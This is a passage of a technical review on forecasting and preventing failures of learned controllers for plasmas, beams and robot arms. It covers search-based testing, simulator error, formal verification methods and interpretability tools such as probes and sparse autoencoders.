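A search that finds no failure proves only that the runs it executed didn't fail in that simulator. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the search didn't draw its runs at random from ordinary conditions. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) states that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation.

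A search that finds no failures can be evidence that none exist, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. Suppose operators initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous sequence exists. Finding nothing lowers that probability to 17 percent if the search would find such a sequence 80 percent of the time, but only to 44 percent if it would find one 20 percent of the time. Operators could estimate the search's success rate by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the controller and counting how many the search finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

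*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives operators a reason not to rely on a single search method. The researchers gave five search methods and random testing 12 hours each on three simulated tasks. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy could complete the same task, which excluded situations that no controller could have handled. Different methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions, so an operator who had used only one would have missed most of what the others found.

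Random testing found the second-highest number of crashes on two of the three tasks. The results for a simulated two-legged robot, for random testing and three of the search methods, show why:

| Method | Runs in 12 hours | Crashes found | Share of runs that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8% |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3% |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6% |
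| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3% |

Random testing did well because it spends no time choosing the next test. That advantage would disappear on a physical machine, where each run is expensive. QDFuzz would then find about three times as many crashes as random testing in the same number of runs. A method can also find many crashes that are similar to each other. On a driving simulator, MDPFuzz found the most crashes of any method, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, while the crashes from random testing fell into about six.

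Other searches depend on the shape of the failure region. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a method for testing a driving controller by repeatedly adding trials between settings with different outcomes until it locates the boundary of the failures. The paper also reports running the full grid of 1,152 trials once in simulation to check the result. But this kind of method can miss a small pocket of failures between two settings that both succeed, because it adds trials only where outcomes differ.

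### When the simulator is wrong

These searches can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Researchers can check how much a policy depends on its simulator by training it on one model and testing it on others. Choi, Nam and Seo did this in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, using a simulated ITER-scale plasma.

Their policy controls two quantities: the thermal energy stored in the plasma and the edge safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma near its edge and helps indicate how close the plasma is to instability. Every half second, the policy adjusts the plasma current, the power of the heating beams and the elongation of the plasma's cross-section. Its seven inputs are the settings of those three controls and the measured and target values of the two quantities. During training and testing,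 the simulator made the plasma's properties and the effects of the controls drift at random.

In the first test, the policy had 200 seconds to reach each of 100 pairs of targets within the training range. It brought both quantities within 5 percent of their targets in 85 cases. In 9 of the 15 misses, the current and the beam power both ended at their upper limits, so limited actuator range was part of the problem. The policy also reached the same target from all 12 starting states that Choi and colleagues tried.

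They then added a false offset to the stored-energy reading halfway through a run, with a target of 270 megajoules. The policy brought the false reading back close to the target every time, so the actual energy ended up off target by about the size of the offset. The last column below is the final reading minus the offset.

| Offset added to the reading (MJ) | Final reading (MJ) | Actual energy (MJ) |
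|---|---|---|
| −50 | 268 | 318 |
| −25 | 271 | 296 |
| None | 272 | 272 |
| +25 | 273 | 248 |
| +50 | 273 | 223 |

The policy clearly uses feedback, but the first row should concern anyone trying to predict failures. When a sensor reads 50 megajoules too low, the policy heats the plasma to 18 percent above its target, while both controlled quantities appear to be within tolerance. The robot arm made the same mistake when it kept filling a vial because the balance read low.

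The last test changed the plasma itself. The training simulator used the Bohm/gyro-Bohm model of how heat escapes from the plasma. The team replaced it first with a critical-gradient model (CGM) and then with QLKNN, a neural network that approximates a more detailed physics code. They also changed the plasma's density, the conditions near its edge and the share of beam power it absorbs, which was 40 percent in training, 85 percent with CGM and 100 percent with QLKNN. The table gives the root-mean-square error over both quantities.

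| Simulated plasma | Targets inside the training range | Targets outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| CGM | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| QLKNN | 4.1% | 5.4% |

On the original plasma, the corresponding error was 3.2 percent, although the targets were different. The policy lost some accuracy but never came close to collapse, even with a plasma that absorbed more than twice as much of the heating. This is good evidence that a simulator can be wrong in several respects and still produce a usable policy.

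It is weaker evidence about failures. The simulation could end a run early only if the calculation broke down or the stored energy left the range from 100 to 700 megajoules, so it could not show a disruption. It also left out the delays of the actuators and the lower-level controllers that would carry out the commands. The policy came from a single training run, and because training involves random choices, a second run might produce a policy with different weaknesses. Nobody has tried the policy on a real machine.

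### A benchmark built from past shots

Other simulators are built from a machine's own records, like the one Sonker and colleagues used to train their DIII-D controller. Bao and colleagues took the same approach for RL4F, a benchmark for comparing methods of training plasma controllers. They combined 25 neural networks trained on DIII-D shots and used them to generate artificial versions of 5,882 shots. Each method trains a policy on these artificial shots, and the policy then has to make plasma profiles (how quantities such as temperature vary from the core to the edge) follow a target in the same simulator.

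The June 2026 version compares 12 training methods on four tasks: controlling rotation, density, temperature and pressure. According to Sina's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), a later version has six. No method was best on every task. RAMBO had the smallest error on rotation, but its error on temperature was 3.4 times that of the best method. A good score on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on another, even in the same simulator.

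Bao and colleagues measured the simulator's accuracy by the share of variation it explained in real shots kept out of its training, where 1 is a perfect score. Scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 across all quantities, and from 0.30 to 0.45 for the four numbers that describe the rotation profile. They also trained new networks on the artificial shots to predict the simulator, and these networks scored 0.81 to 0.91 on the same four numbers. The simulated plasma is much easier to predict than the real one, so operators who judge a controller's predictability from simulated runs are likely to be overconfident.

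Several reasonable choices also make RL4F unsuitable for finding rare failures. The artificial shots cover only the steady middle part of each shot, without the ramp-up or ramp-down, and the team removed outliers. In tests, the simulator averages the predictions of its 25 networks, which would mostly hide a sudden collapse predicted by only one of them. These choices matter little for comparing typical accuracy, which is the benchmark's purpose. Bao and colleagues say that good results are not a substitute for tests on a real device, as the cyclotron surrogate at PSI had already shown at 89 turns.

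An experiment on the Swiss tokamak TCV shows how a real shot can reveal what a simulator leaves out. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained a plasma model on 311 past ramp-downs, only five of them from the high-performance plasmas they wanted to control. The model predicted the main quantities to within tens of percent. The team used reinforcement learning to plan a ramp-down in the model, and TCV's ordinary control system carried out the plan, so no learned controller was in the loop.

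One of these shots disrupted when the plasma moved vertically out of control. Small errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had greatly increased the growth rate of the vertical instability, and the training had assumed that the control system would keep this gap as planned. The team then added random gap errors to the training. Similar errors occurred in later shots, but the growth rate no longer rose in the same way. The plan also worked in both attempts with 20 percent more current than in any earlier ramp-down of this kind. One disruption was acceptable on a small machine given what the team learned from it, but Wang and colleagues describe the risk as intolerable at the high currents and energies of future reactors.

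### What understanding the controller would change

Some of these limits exist because the controller is opaque. The imitation network described earlier corrects deviations perfectly up to 0.01 and sends no correction for larger ones. An engineer who understood the network would know that it is dangerous. A tester would have to try a deviation larger than 0.01 to find out, and has no particular reason to pick that number. Similarly, 300 good commands don't guarantee that the 301st will be good if nobody knows the rule that produced them. Someone who knows that the rule is u = −0.9x can work out every command in advance.

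Other limits would remain even if engineers understood every weight in the network. The simulator could still be wrong about the plasma, and future disturbances would still be random. Two measurement problems would also limit any forecast.

The first is that nobody knows the exact state of the plant. If small differences between two runs grow exponentially at a rate λ, a forecast that begins with a small error becomes useless after a time

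T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

The tolerance is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. Suppose errors grow tenfold every 23 milliseconds (λ = 100 per second). If the initial error is one thousandth of the tolerance, it can grow tenfold three times before the forecast fails, so the horizon is 3 × 23 = 69 milliseconds. A sensor ten times better allows one more tenfold increase, which adds only 23 milliseconds. Doubling the horizon to 138 milliseconds would require either a sensor a thousand times better or half the growth rate.

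The forecast horizon can be much shorter. Wang and colleagues express the growth rate of TCV's vertical instability in units of 1,000 per second. At a rate of 1,000 per second, an uncorrected error grows tenfold every 2.3 milliseconds, so the same initial accuracy gives a forecast of about 7 milliseconds.

The formula applies to the closed loop, including the controller's corrections. If the controller is working, small differences shrink and λ is negative, so this kind of error doesn't limit the forecast. The horizon shortens when the controller stops correcting deviations or begins to amplify them, which is also when operators most need a forecast.

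### Two states with the same reading

The second problem is that different states of the plant can produce the same observation. The offset test by Choi and colleagues suggests an example. Imagine two plasmas in which the policy receives the same seven numbers:

| | Plasma A | Plasma B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual stored energy | 270 MJ | 320 MJ |
| Sensor error | None | Reads 50 MJ too low |
| Stored energy, as measured | 270 MJ | 270 MJ |
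| The other six numbers | The same | The same |

Plasma B could reach the higher energy with identical settings if it absorbed more of the beam power, which the policy cannot measure. Suppose plasma B is going to fail and plasma A is not. A monitor that uses only these seven numbers gets the same input in both cases, so without randomness it must make the same decision. It either raises a false alarm for plasma A or misses the failure of plasma B. Adding randomness does not help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same for both plasmas.

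A different measurement might help, but more computing power, a better algorithm or a full explanation of the controller would not, since none of them adds information about the plasma. A second, independent energy sensor would show 320 megajoules in plasma B, and the disagreement between the sensors would reveal the fault. A memory of past readings can also help if the two plasmas had different histories. In the offset test, the reading jumped by up to 50 megajoules at once, which a monitor comparing successive readings could have detected. If the sensor had drifted gradually over an hour, there would have been no jump.

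### When a statistical warning still works

Operators can often tell which conditions are riskier without predicting the path a failure will take. At JET, raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes in one type of plasma increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 percent, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite.

Such a warning works if something operators can measure changes the odds of failure, future runs resemble past ones, and there have been enough past failures. By the usual standards, about 40 shots at each current would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 50 percent. Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 failures in 10,000 would take about 80,000 runs under each condition. Statistical warnings are therefore most useful for common failures, or for early steps that occur much more often than the final harm. Operators could get a weak warning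 even for the two plasmas with the same readings. If 1 in 50 plasmas with those readings turned out to be failing, operators could reasonably reduce the heating in all of them.

Warnings also work well when many different paths to failure pass through the same condition. In the scalar plant with the limited power supply, almost any deviation above 0.5 ends in failure, whatever sequence of disturbances led to it, so a monitor needs to watch only the size of the deviation. Zolfagharian and colleagues found something similar on the cart-and-pole task. They grouped similar states and trained a classifier on which groups appeared in a run, but not their order. It identified failing runs with 97 percent accuracy on this task and 99 percent on the valley task. In one typical condition, the cart was near the right-hand end of its track with the pole leaning strongly to the right. The controller then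 had to push the cart further right to save the pole, and the cart ran off the track. However, the classifier used the complete run, including its last moments, so these figures don't show how early a warning could come.

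## Can verification prove that a dangerous sequence will not occur?

Testing covers only the runs that someone executes. Formal verification is a way of reasoning about every run that could begin in a chosen set of states, including runs that nobody has imagined. When it succeeds, the result has this form:

For every starting state x(0) in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances in W, the state x(t) stays outside U for t = 0, 1, …, H.

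A safety proof shows that no path from the starting states X₀ can reach the unsafe set U within H steps under any disturbances in W, the set that the engineers allow for. It also requires the engineers to write down the plant's equations. Such a proof suits multi-step failures because it covers every combination of small errors within W, so nobody has to guess the trigger or the path.

### Computing the reachable set

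The most direct method is to compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the system could be in after each step. An exact calculation is rarely possible for a neural network in a nonlinear plant, so verification programs compute a larger set that certainly contains the true one:

1. Start with a box, a range for each state variable, that contains X₀.
2. Bound the commands that the network could send from anywhere in the box.
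3. Pass the bounds on the state and the command through the plant's equations, with the worst disturbances added. This gives a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps U. If it doesn't, repeat from step 2.

If the boxes stay clear of U for H steps, the system is proven safe for those steps. If one of these boxes also lies entirely inside the box before it, the system can never leave that earlier box, and the proof holds for all time. If a box overlaps U, the system may be able to fail, or the box may just include states the system can't reach.

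The scalar plant from earlier, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the good controller u = −0.9x, shows how boxes become too big. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The next state is 0.3x, so the true interval runs from 0.27 to 0.33 and its width shrinks from 0.2 to 0.06. A program that bounds x and u separately calculates that 1.2x is between 1.08 and 1.32 and that u is between −0.99 and −0.81. Adding these gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.51, which is seven times as wide as the true one.

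| Step | True interval | True width | Interval from separate bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.081 to 0.099 | 0.018 | −0.35 to 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.024 to 0.030 | 0.005 | −0.90 to 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.002 | −1.94 to 1.95 | 3.89 |

If any deviation above 1.5 is unsafe, the program raises a false warning at step 4, when the real system is almost exactly on target. The program in effect ignores the feedback, because it bounds x and u separately and so allows combinations that can't occur, such as x = 1.1 with u = −0.81, when the controller would send −0.99. For a controller u = −kx, the width grows by a factor of 1.2 + k per step, so a stronger correction makes the bounds widen faster.

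### Keeping the link between state and command

A better program bounds the command by two lines that depend on x. Suppose it can show that a network's command is always within 0.01 of −0.9x. The next state is then between 0.3x − 0.01 and 0.3x + 0.01. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, that gives a range of 0.26 to 0.34, a width of 0.08. The width keeps shrinking over later steps and settles near 0.03.

These lines come from the network's individual units. In a ReLU network, like the one at DIII-D, each hidden unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z is positive throughout the box, the unit outputs z, and if z is negative throughout, it outputs zero. The program has to approximate only when z could have either sign. If z ranges from −1 to 1, for example, the output lies between the lines z/2 and (z + 1)/2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*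 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines such lines, working backwards from the output to the input. The verifier can include the plant's equations in the same calculation. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

The other remedy is to split the starting set. Cutting the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 into ten pieces means that even separate bounds turn each piece into an interval 0.042 wide, and together the ten cover a width of 0.096 instead of 0.42. Splitting also improves the linear bounds, since fewer units have an uncertain sign in a smaller box. α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds and keeps splitting the boxes where they are inconclusive, handling tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

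Splitting requires more computation as the number of variables grows. If each variable is split into ten pieces, there are ten boxes for one variable, a million for six, and 10¹³² for the 132 inputs of the DIII-D network. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes this "curse of dimensionality" as a limit on reachability analysis. Analysing the plant along with the network is also difficult. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), some programs use methods from control theory to analyse both the network and the dynamics, which restricts what they can do with the network. Others use a separate method for each and then have to work across two different representations.

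### Working backwards from the harm

Verification can also start from the unsafe set and work backwards to the states that lead to it. Suppose the scalar plant's power supply is limited to 0.1 and any deviation above 1 is unsafe. Even with the strongest correction, the next state is 1.2x − 0.1, so every state above 0.917 becomes unsafe in one step, and every state above 0.847 becomes unsafe within two. As the number of steps grows, this boundary approaches 0.5, the recovery limit found earlier. Engineers call the states beyond that limit, from which recovery is impossible, the losing set.

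Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis can prove that a dangerous sequence will not occur in a nonlinear plant. For each state on a grid, it computes the smallest safety margin that the worst disturbances could cause before the time horizon. A state is safe if this margin is positive. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends the method to controllers that act on an imperfect estimate of the state. The extended method assumes the most harmful estimation error within a stated bound. This matters for a plasma or a beam, because no controller has access to its exact state.

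The grid again takes the most computation. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points and six would need about a trillion.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Two other kinds of proof avoid following the system step by step. A Lyapunov function, V(x), is a number comparable to an energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the inequality

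V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t))

holds for some κ between 0 and 1, throughout a region that the system cannot leave, then V falls by at least the fraction κ at every step and the system approaches its target. For the scalar plant with the good controller, V = x² works. The next state is 0.3x, so the next V is 0.09V, and κ = 0.91. One line of algebra covers runs of any length.

With the power supply limited to 0.1, the same V works for deviations up to 0.49, but κ drops to 0.008. V falls very slowly near the edge of that region, and it rises for deviations above 0.5.

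A barrier function, h(x), measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The system stays safe if, in every safe state,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The margin may therefore shrink only slowly when it is small, as with the flask that had to stay below 80 °C. The laboratory filter applies this rule by changing commands, whereas a verifier checks that the learned controller's own commands already satisfy it in every safe state. A barrier function proves only that the system avoids harm, while a Lyapunov function also proves that it reaches its target.

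Finding a suitable V or h is the difficult part. Developers often train a second network to represent the function, then check the inequality with a verifier. In the check that Li and colleagues describe for a Lyapunov function, every state in a box must meet one of two conditions. Either V falls by enough and the next state is still in the box, or V already exceeds a threshold and the state lies outside the region that the proof covers. A controller may still be safe if the search for V fails, since another function might have worked.

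### What researchers have proved

Recent proofs concern small simulated systems. Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft taxiing by camera and a lunar rover steered by a neural network. Davydov (2025) trained a pendulum controller and proved that any two runs move closer together, a property called contraction (*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*). Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained controllers to be easy to verify (*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*). Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repaired controllers that had failed verification (*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*).

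| Work | System | State variables | Horizon | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 20 seconds | Up to 2 seconds |
| Lin and colleagues | Rover | 3 | 5 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Davydov | Inverted pendulum | 2 | Unlimited, while runs stay in the region | Not given |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Quadrotor | 6 | 20 steps (8 seconds) | Not given |
| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control | 2 | Unlimited | 19 seconds, with repair |
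| Kresse and colleagues | Spacecraft docking | 4 | Over 850 steps, until docked | 15 to 65 minutes, with repair |

In the taxiing case, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses those estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images of a runway. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway as long as the errors remained within bounds that covered 99.68 percent of those they had measured. With bounds that covered 99.7 percent, the original controller was no longer safe in the worst case, though controllers with other steering gains were. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on rare errors, and a test set contains few examples of them.

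For the rover, bounding the network's commands with α,β-CROWN took nearly all of the 30 minutes. Lin and colleagues also compared their method with random testing, using the conventional planner that the network had learned to imitate. They simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random estimation errors, but these runs missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found. Random testing would probably miss such states if a collision requires several errors in a row in the same harmful direction, because random errors tend to cancel out.

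False warnings like the one in the scalar example also occur here. NNV 2.0 is an established tool that passes sets forward from step to step. On a simplified rover task, the region it marked as unsafe was 1.9 times as large as the one from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis at a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. Lin and colleagues attribute the growth to errors that accumulate each time the tool encloses a set in a box.

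Davydov's certificate covers pendulum angles up to about 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. He began with a 16 by 16 grid and refined it whenever training stalled. Contraction means that small differences between two runs shrink, so a forecast doesn't lose accuracy when the starting state isn't known exactly.

Training can make a controller easier to verify without changing its behaviour much. Chaudhury and colleagues computed reachable sets during training and penalised large ones. Two of their policies for a simple wheeled vehicle behaved almost identically, but the one trained with the stronger penalty had much tighter bounds. A safe controller can fail verification if its bounds are too loose. In another test, a simple linear policy avoided both obstacles in every simulated run, but its computed bounds overlapped one of them. Li and colleagues report that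 training on the verifier's bounds produced a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification finds a possible failure, forbidding the command just before it may be too late to prevent it. A car about to hit an obstacle may have been going too fast to stop for several steps, so it would have to brake earlier.

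Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, searches backwards from a failure for an earlier correction. If no alternative command at the last step avoids the unsafe set, it goes back one step and tries again. It accepts a correction only if the controller can stay safe from every state that might follow, up to the step where the original failure occurred. It then changes the controller only in the affected region and repeats the verification.

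On the cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front. This took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the definition of a collision and could propose only full braking. It took 2 seconds when the program was also given the exact losing set. Retraining and re-verifying ordinary ReLU controllers with the same information took an average of 1,760 seconds.

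No entrant in a 2025 verification competition could verify the full starting region of the docking task. Kresse and colleagues verified three controllers of their own on a larger region, after repairing two of them. One of the two had been safe in all 1,000 simulated runs but needed changes in five of the small cells into which it divides its inputs. The other had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total.

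In a third task, steering a car between obstacles, the original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. The verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO removed this possible collision in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some in places that the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the collision was a rare but real failure or a product of loose bounds.

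ReachECO works only with controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells and send one fixed command for each cell. The DIII-D network isn't this kind of controller.

### How hard is the problem in principle?

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, so the 256 hidden units in the DIII-D network have up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of states. Chaudhury and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exactly checking how a ReLU network's outputs relate to its inputs is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can complete every such check in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

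Other versions of the problem are at least as hard, and some are harder. According to *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025), checking networks that use low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard. Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, which means no algorithm can settle every case.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular controller is hard to verify. In a small box of inputs, bounds may show that most units are always on or always off, leaving few combinations to check. The results also don't rule out fast methods that sometimes answer "unknown", as the practical tools do. But they do mean that operators shouldn't count on a future program that verifies every finished network quickly and conclusively. An operator who will need a proof should make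 it a requirement before training begins, when developers can still choose a small network and penalise loose bounds.

### The proof covers the model

The main objection to verification is that it proves properties of equations that the machine may not follow. In the earlier example of a simulator with the wrong multiplier (1.0 instead of 1.2), a verifier would correctly prove that the weak controller, u = −0.15x, shrinks deviations in the simulator, although deviations grow under it on the real plant. In a real case, the surrogate model at PSI was accurate on past records but produced an unstable policy at 89 turns, so a valid proof based on that model could still have misled the operators.

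The model can also leave out part of the system. Most of the trouble at high beam current came from the reset routine, so a proof about the policy alone would have missed it. The computer that runs the controller may also compute a slightly different function from the network in the proof. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* points out that finite-precision arithmetic can introduce an error at every operation, and these errors can add up to an unsafe decision.

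One reply is to prove safety for a range of plants instead of a single one. If the multiplier could be anything from 1.0 to 1.2, the weak controller fails the check, because deviations might grow by 5 percent, while u = −0.9x passes easily. Random disturbances can go into the proof as well. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov inequality that lets a disturbance add up to an amount d to V at each step:

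V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)) + d

The system then stays in the region where V ≤ ρ if it starts there and d/κ ≤ ρ. For the scalar plant with V = |x|, κ = 0.7 and disturbances of up to 0.1, any run that starts within 0.143 of the target stays within that distance.

A proof that allows for model error is convincing when engineers know how large the error can be. Often they don't, and if they allow for large errors, there may be no controller that passes. Bao and colleagues' simulator of the DIII-D tokamak explained only 30 to 45 percent of the variance in the plasma's rotation, so its typical errors were about 74 to 84 percent of the rotation's standard deviation. A proof that allowed for errors of that size would probably guarantee very little about rotation.

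Another reply is to check the proof's assumptions while the machine runs. In the example with the wrong multiplier, the model predicts that a deviation of 0.1 will shrink to 0.085. If the next reading is 0.105, the plant has left the range that the proof covers, and the operators can stop relying on the proof. Such a check can reveal a hidden modelling error, but it helps only if the sensors detect the difference while recovery is still possible.

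The third reply is to prove less about the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (2024) describes a method in which engineers first use logic to prove that the plant stays safe indefinitely as long as every command lies within a certain envelope, such as "brake if the car ahead is closer than the stopping distance". They then check only that the network's commands stay inside the envelope, which involves the network alone. Alternatively, a small safety layer can enforce the envelope whatever the network does, and the proof needs to cover only that layer. I think this is the most promising route for large networks, since the proof no longer gets harder as the network grows.

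A barrier-function filter still needs a model of the plant, and it can create new problems. In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) point out that these filters can make a system settle permanently in a state its designers didn't want. For example, a robot that halts in front of an obstacle meets the safety condition but doesn't finish its task. They propose computing reachable sets during operation to detect such states in advance.

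### Fusion devices and accelerators

No published work appears to have verified a learned controller for a fusion plasma or a particle beam in closed loop. The nearest example is a CERN study, *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023), in which researchers used three tools to check a neural network that controls a cooling tower at the LHC, along with its code. The network runs on a programmable logic controller, a type of industrial computer. These checks can show that the network never sends a forbidden command for a given range of readings, but they don't show what the tower would do over many steps. Fernandez Adiego (2024), of CERN, notes that an international standard published in 2023 recommends formal methods for neural networks in critical systems.

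The plasma is a bigger obstacle to verification than the size of the DIII-D network. The network has 256 hidden units, the same number as the one Lin and colleagues used for their simplified rover task. But the rover has three state variables and short equations, while the DIII-D network takes in 132 readings from a plasma whose behaviour also depends on temperatures and pressures that the sensors don't measure. A proof would have to cover every internal profile consistent with the readings. It would also have to cover many time steps. At 250 microseconds per step, a chain of events like the one on NSTX takes about 120 steps, and a three-second test takes 12,000.

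Proving a narrower claim looks more feasible. A plasma's vertical position has a known instability, and engineers could try to prove that a controller like the one on EXL-50U keeps the position within limits for a stated range of growth rates. If that range had included the growth rates during the ramp-down, the attempt might have exposed the controller's weakness before shot 20177. At PSI, the policy acts only every ten seconds and normally needs fewer than ten steps, so the proof would cover a short horizon. The hard part would be finding equations that stay accurate when the number of turns changes or the machine drifts.

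## Can looking inside the network show why and when it will fail?

A proof can rule out a failure, but it needs equations for the plant and doesn't explain the controller's commands. Interpretability researchers try to explain those commands from the network's internal activity, the numbers its units compute between observation and command. An operator who knew that a controller was acting on a mistaken estimate might foresee the next steps of a failure. Researchers can train a probe to extract one chosen quantity from the activity, split the activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, or replace the network with a simpler controller that people can read.

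Most of the recent evidence comes from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are large networks, often with billions of weights, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

### Probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity in one layer:

estimate = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers that the layer produces at one moment. Engineers fit the weights w and the constant b on recordings for which they know the right answer, such as whether the gripper is holding something. If the probe also works on new recordings, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to read. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which probes read object positions and actions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90 percent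 accuracy. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) studies how widely such probes work across VLAs.

Researchers often score a probe or an alarm by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case where a fact is true gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it is false. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a VLA, while it ran a physical arm that placed a pot and its lid on a stove. The median AUROC was 0.998 in the part of the network that processes images and words.

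But an untrained copy of the same network scored 0.87 there, because its input already included the camera image and joint readings. A high score can therefore reflect the input more than what the network has learned. In the part that generates movements, the untrained copy scored 0.51.

Probes have two other weaknesses. Engineers have to choose in advance what a probe measures, so a probe for the gripper won't reveal that the network confuses a lid with a plate. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses.

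### Sparse autoencoders

The individual units in a large network are hard to read because each one usually responds to a mixture of things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity x as a sum of fixed directions uᵢ, each with a strength αᵢ that is zero or positive:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Researchers call each direction a feature. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating the strengths, to minimise

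‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum after it is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In a made-up example, a layer has two units and three available directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), but it also equals 2 times (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstruct the activity exactly, but the penalty is 2.8λ with two features and 2λ with one, so training favours the single feature. If this activity appears whenever the gripper is about to close, the single feature tracks closing, although neither unit does so alone.

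*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models. It also describes an ambitious goal called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it won't behave dangerously. The robot results are far from that goal. Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoder for OpenVLA had 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time, and left roughly a fifth of the variation in the activity unexplained.

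Small errors in reconstructing a network's activity can make a robot fail. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity in one middle layer of OpenVLA with an autoencoder's reconstruction in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. The reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variation, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. OpenVLA outputs each part of a movement as one of 256 fixed values, and Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors changed some of these outputs and then compounded in closed loop. The same replacement in π0.5, which produces continuous movements, left success above 95 percent.

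### Naming a feature

Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), names features by a fixed rule. Before looking at any activity, the researchers list concepts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They can name a feature after a concept if the concept is true in at least 90 percent of the cases where the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5 percent of the cases where the concept is true. If several concepts qualify, they choose the one for which the feature is active in the largest share of the concept's cases. The name is confirmed only if it meets the same standard on episodes not used to choose it.

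The researchers applied MIND to three VLAs:

| Policy | Tasks | Test of the names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 30 tasks in three groups: Spatial, Object and Goal | 8 of 20 starting states, and one unseen task per group |
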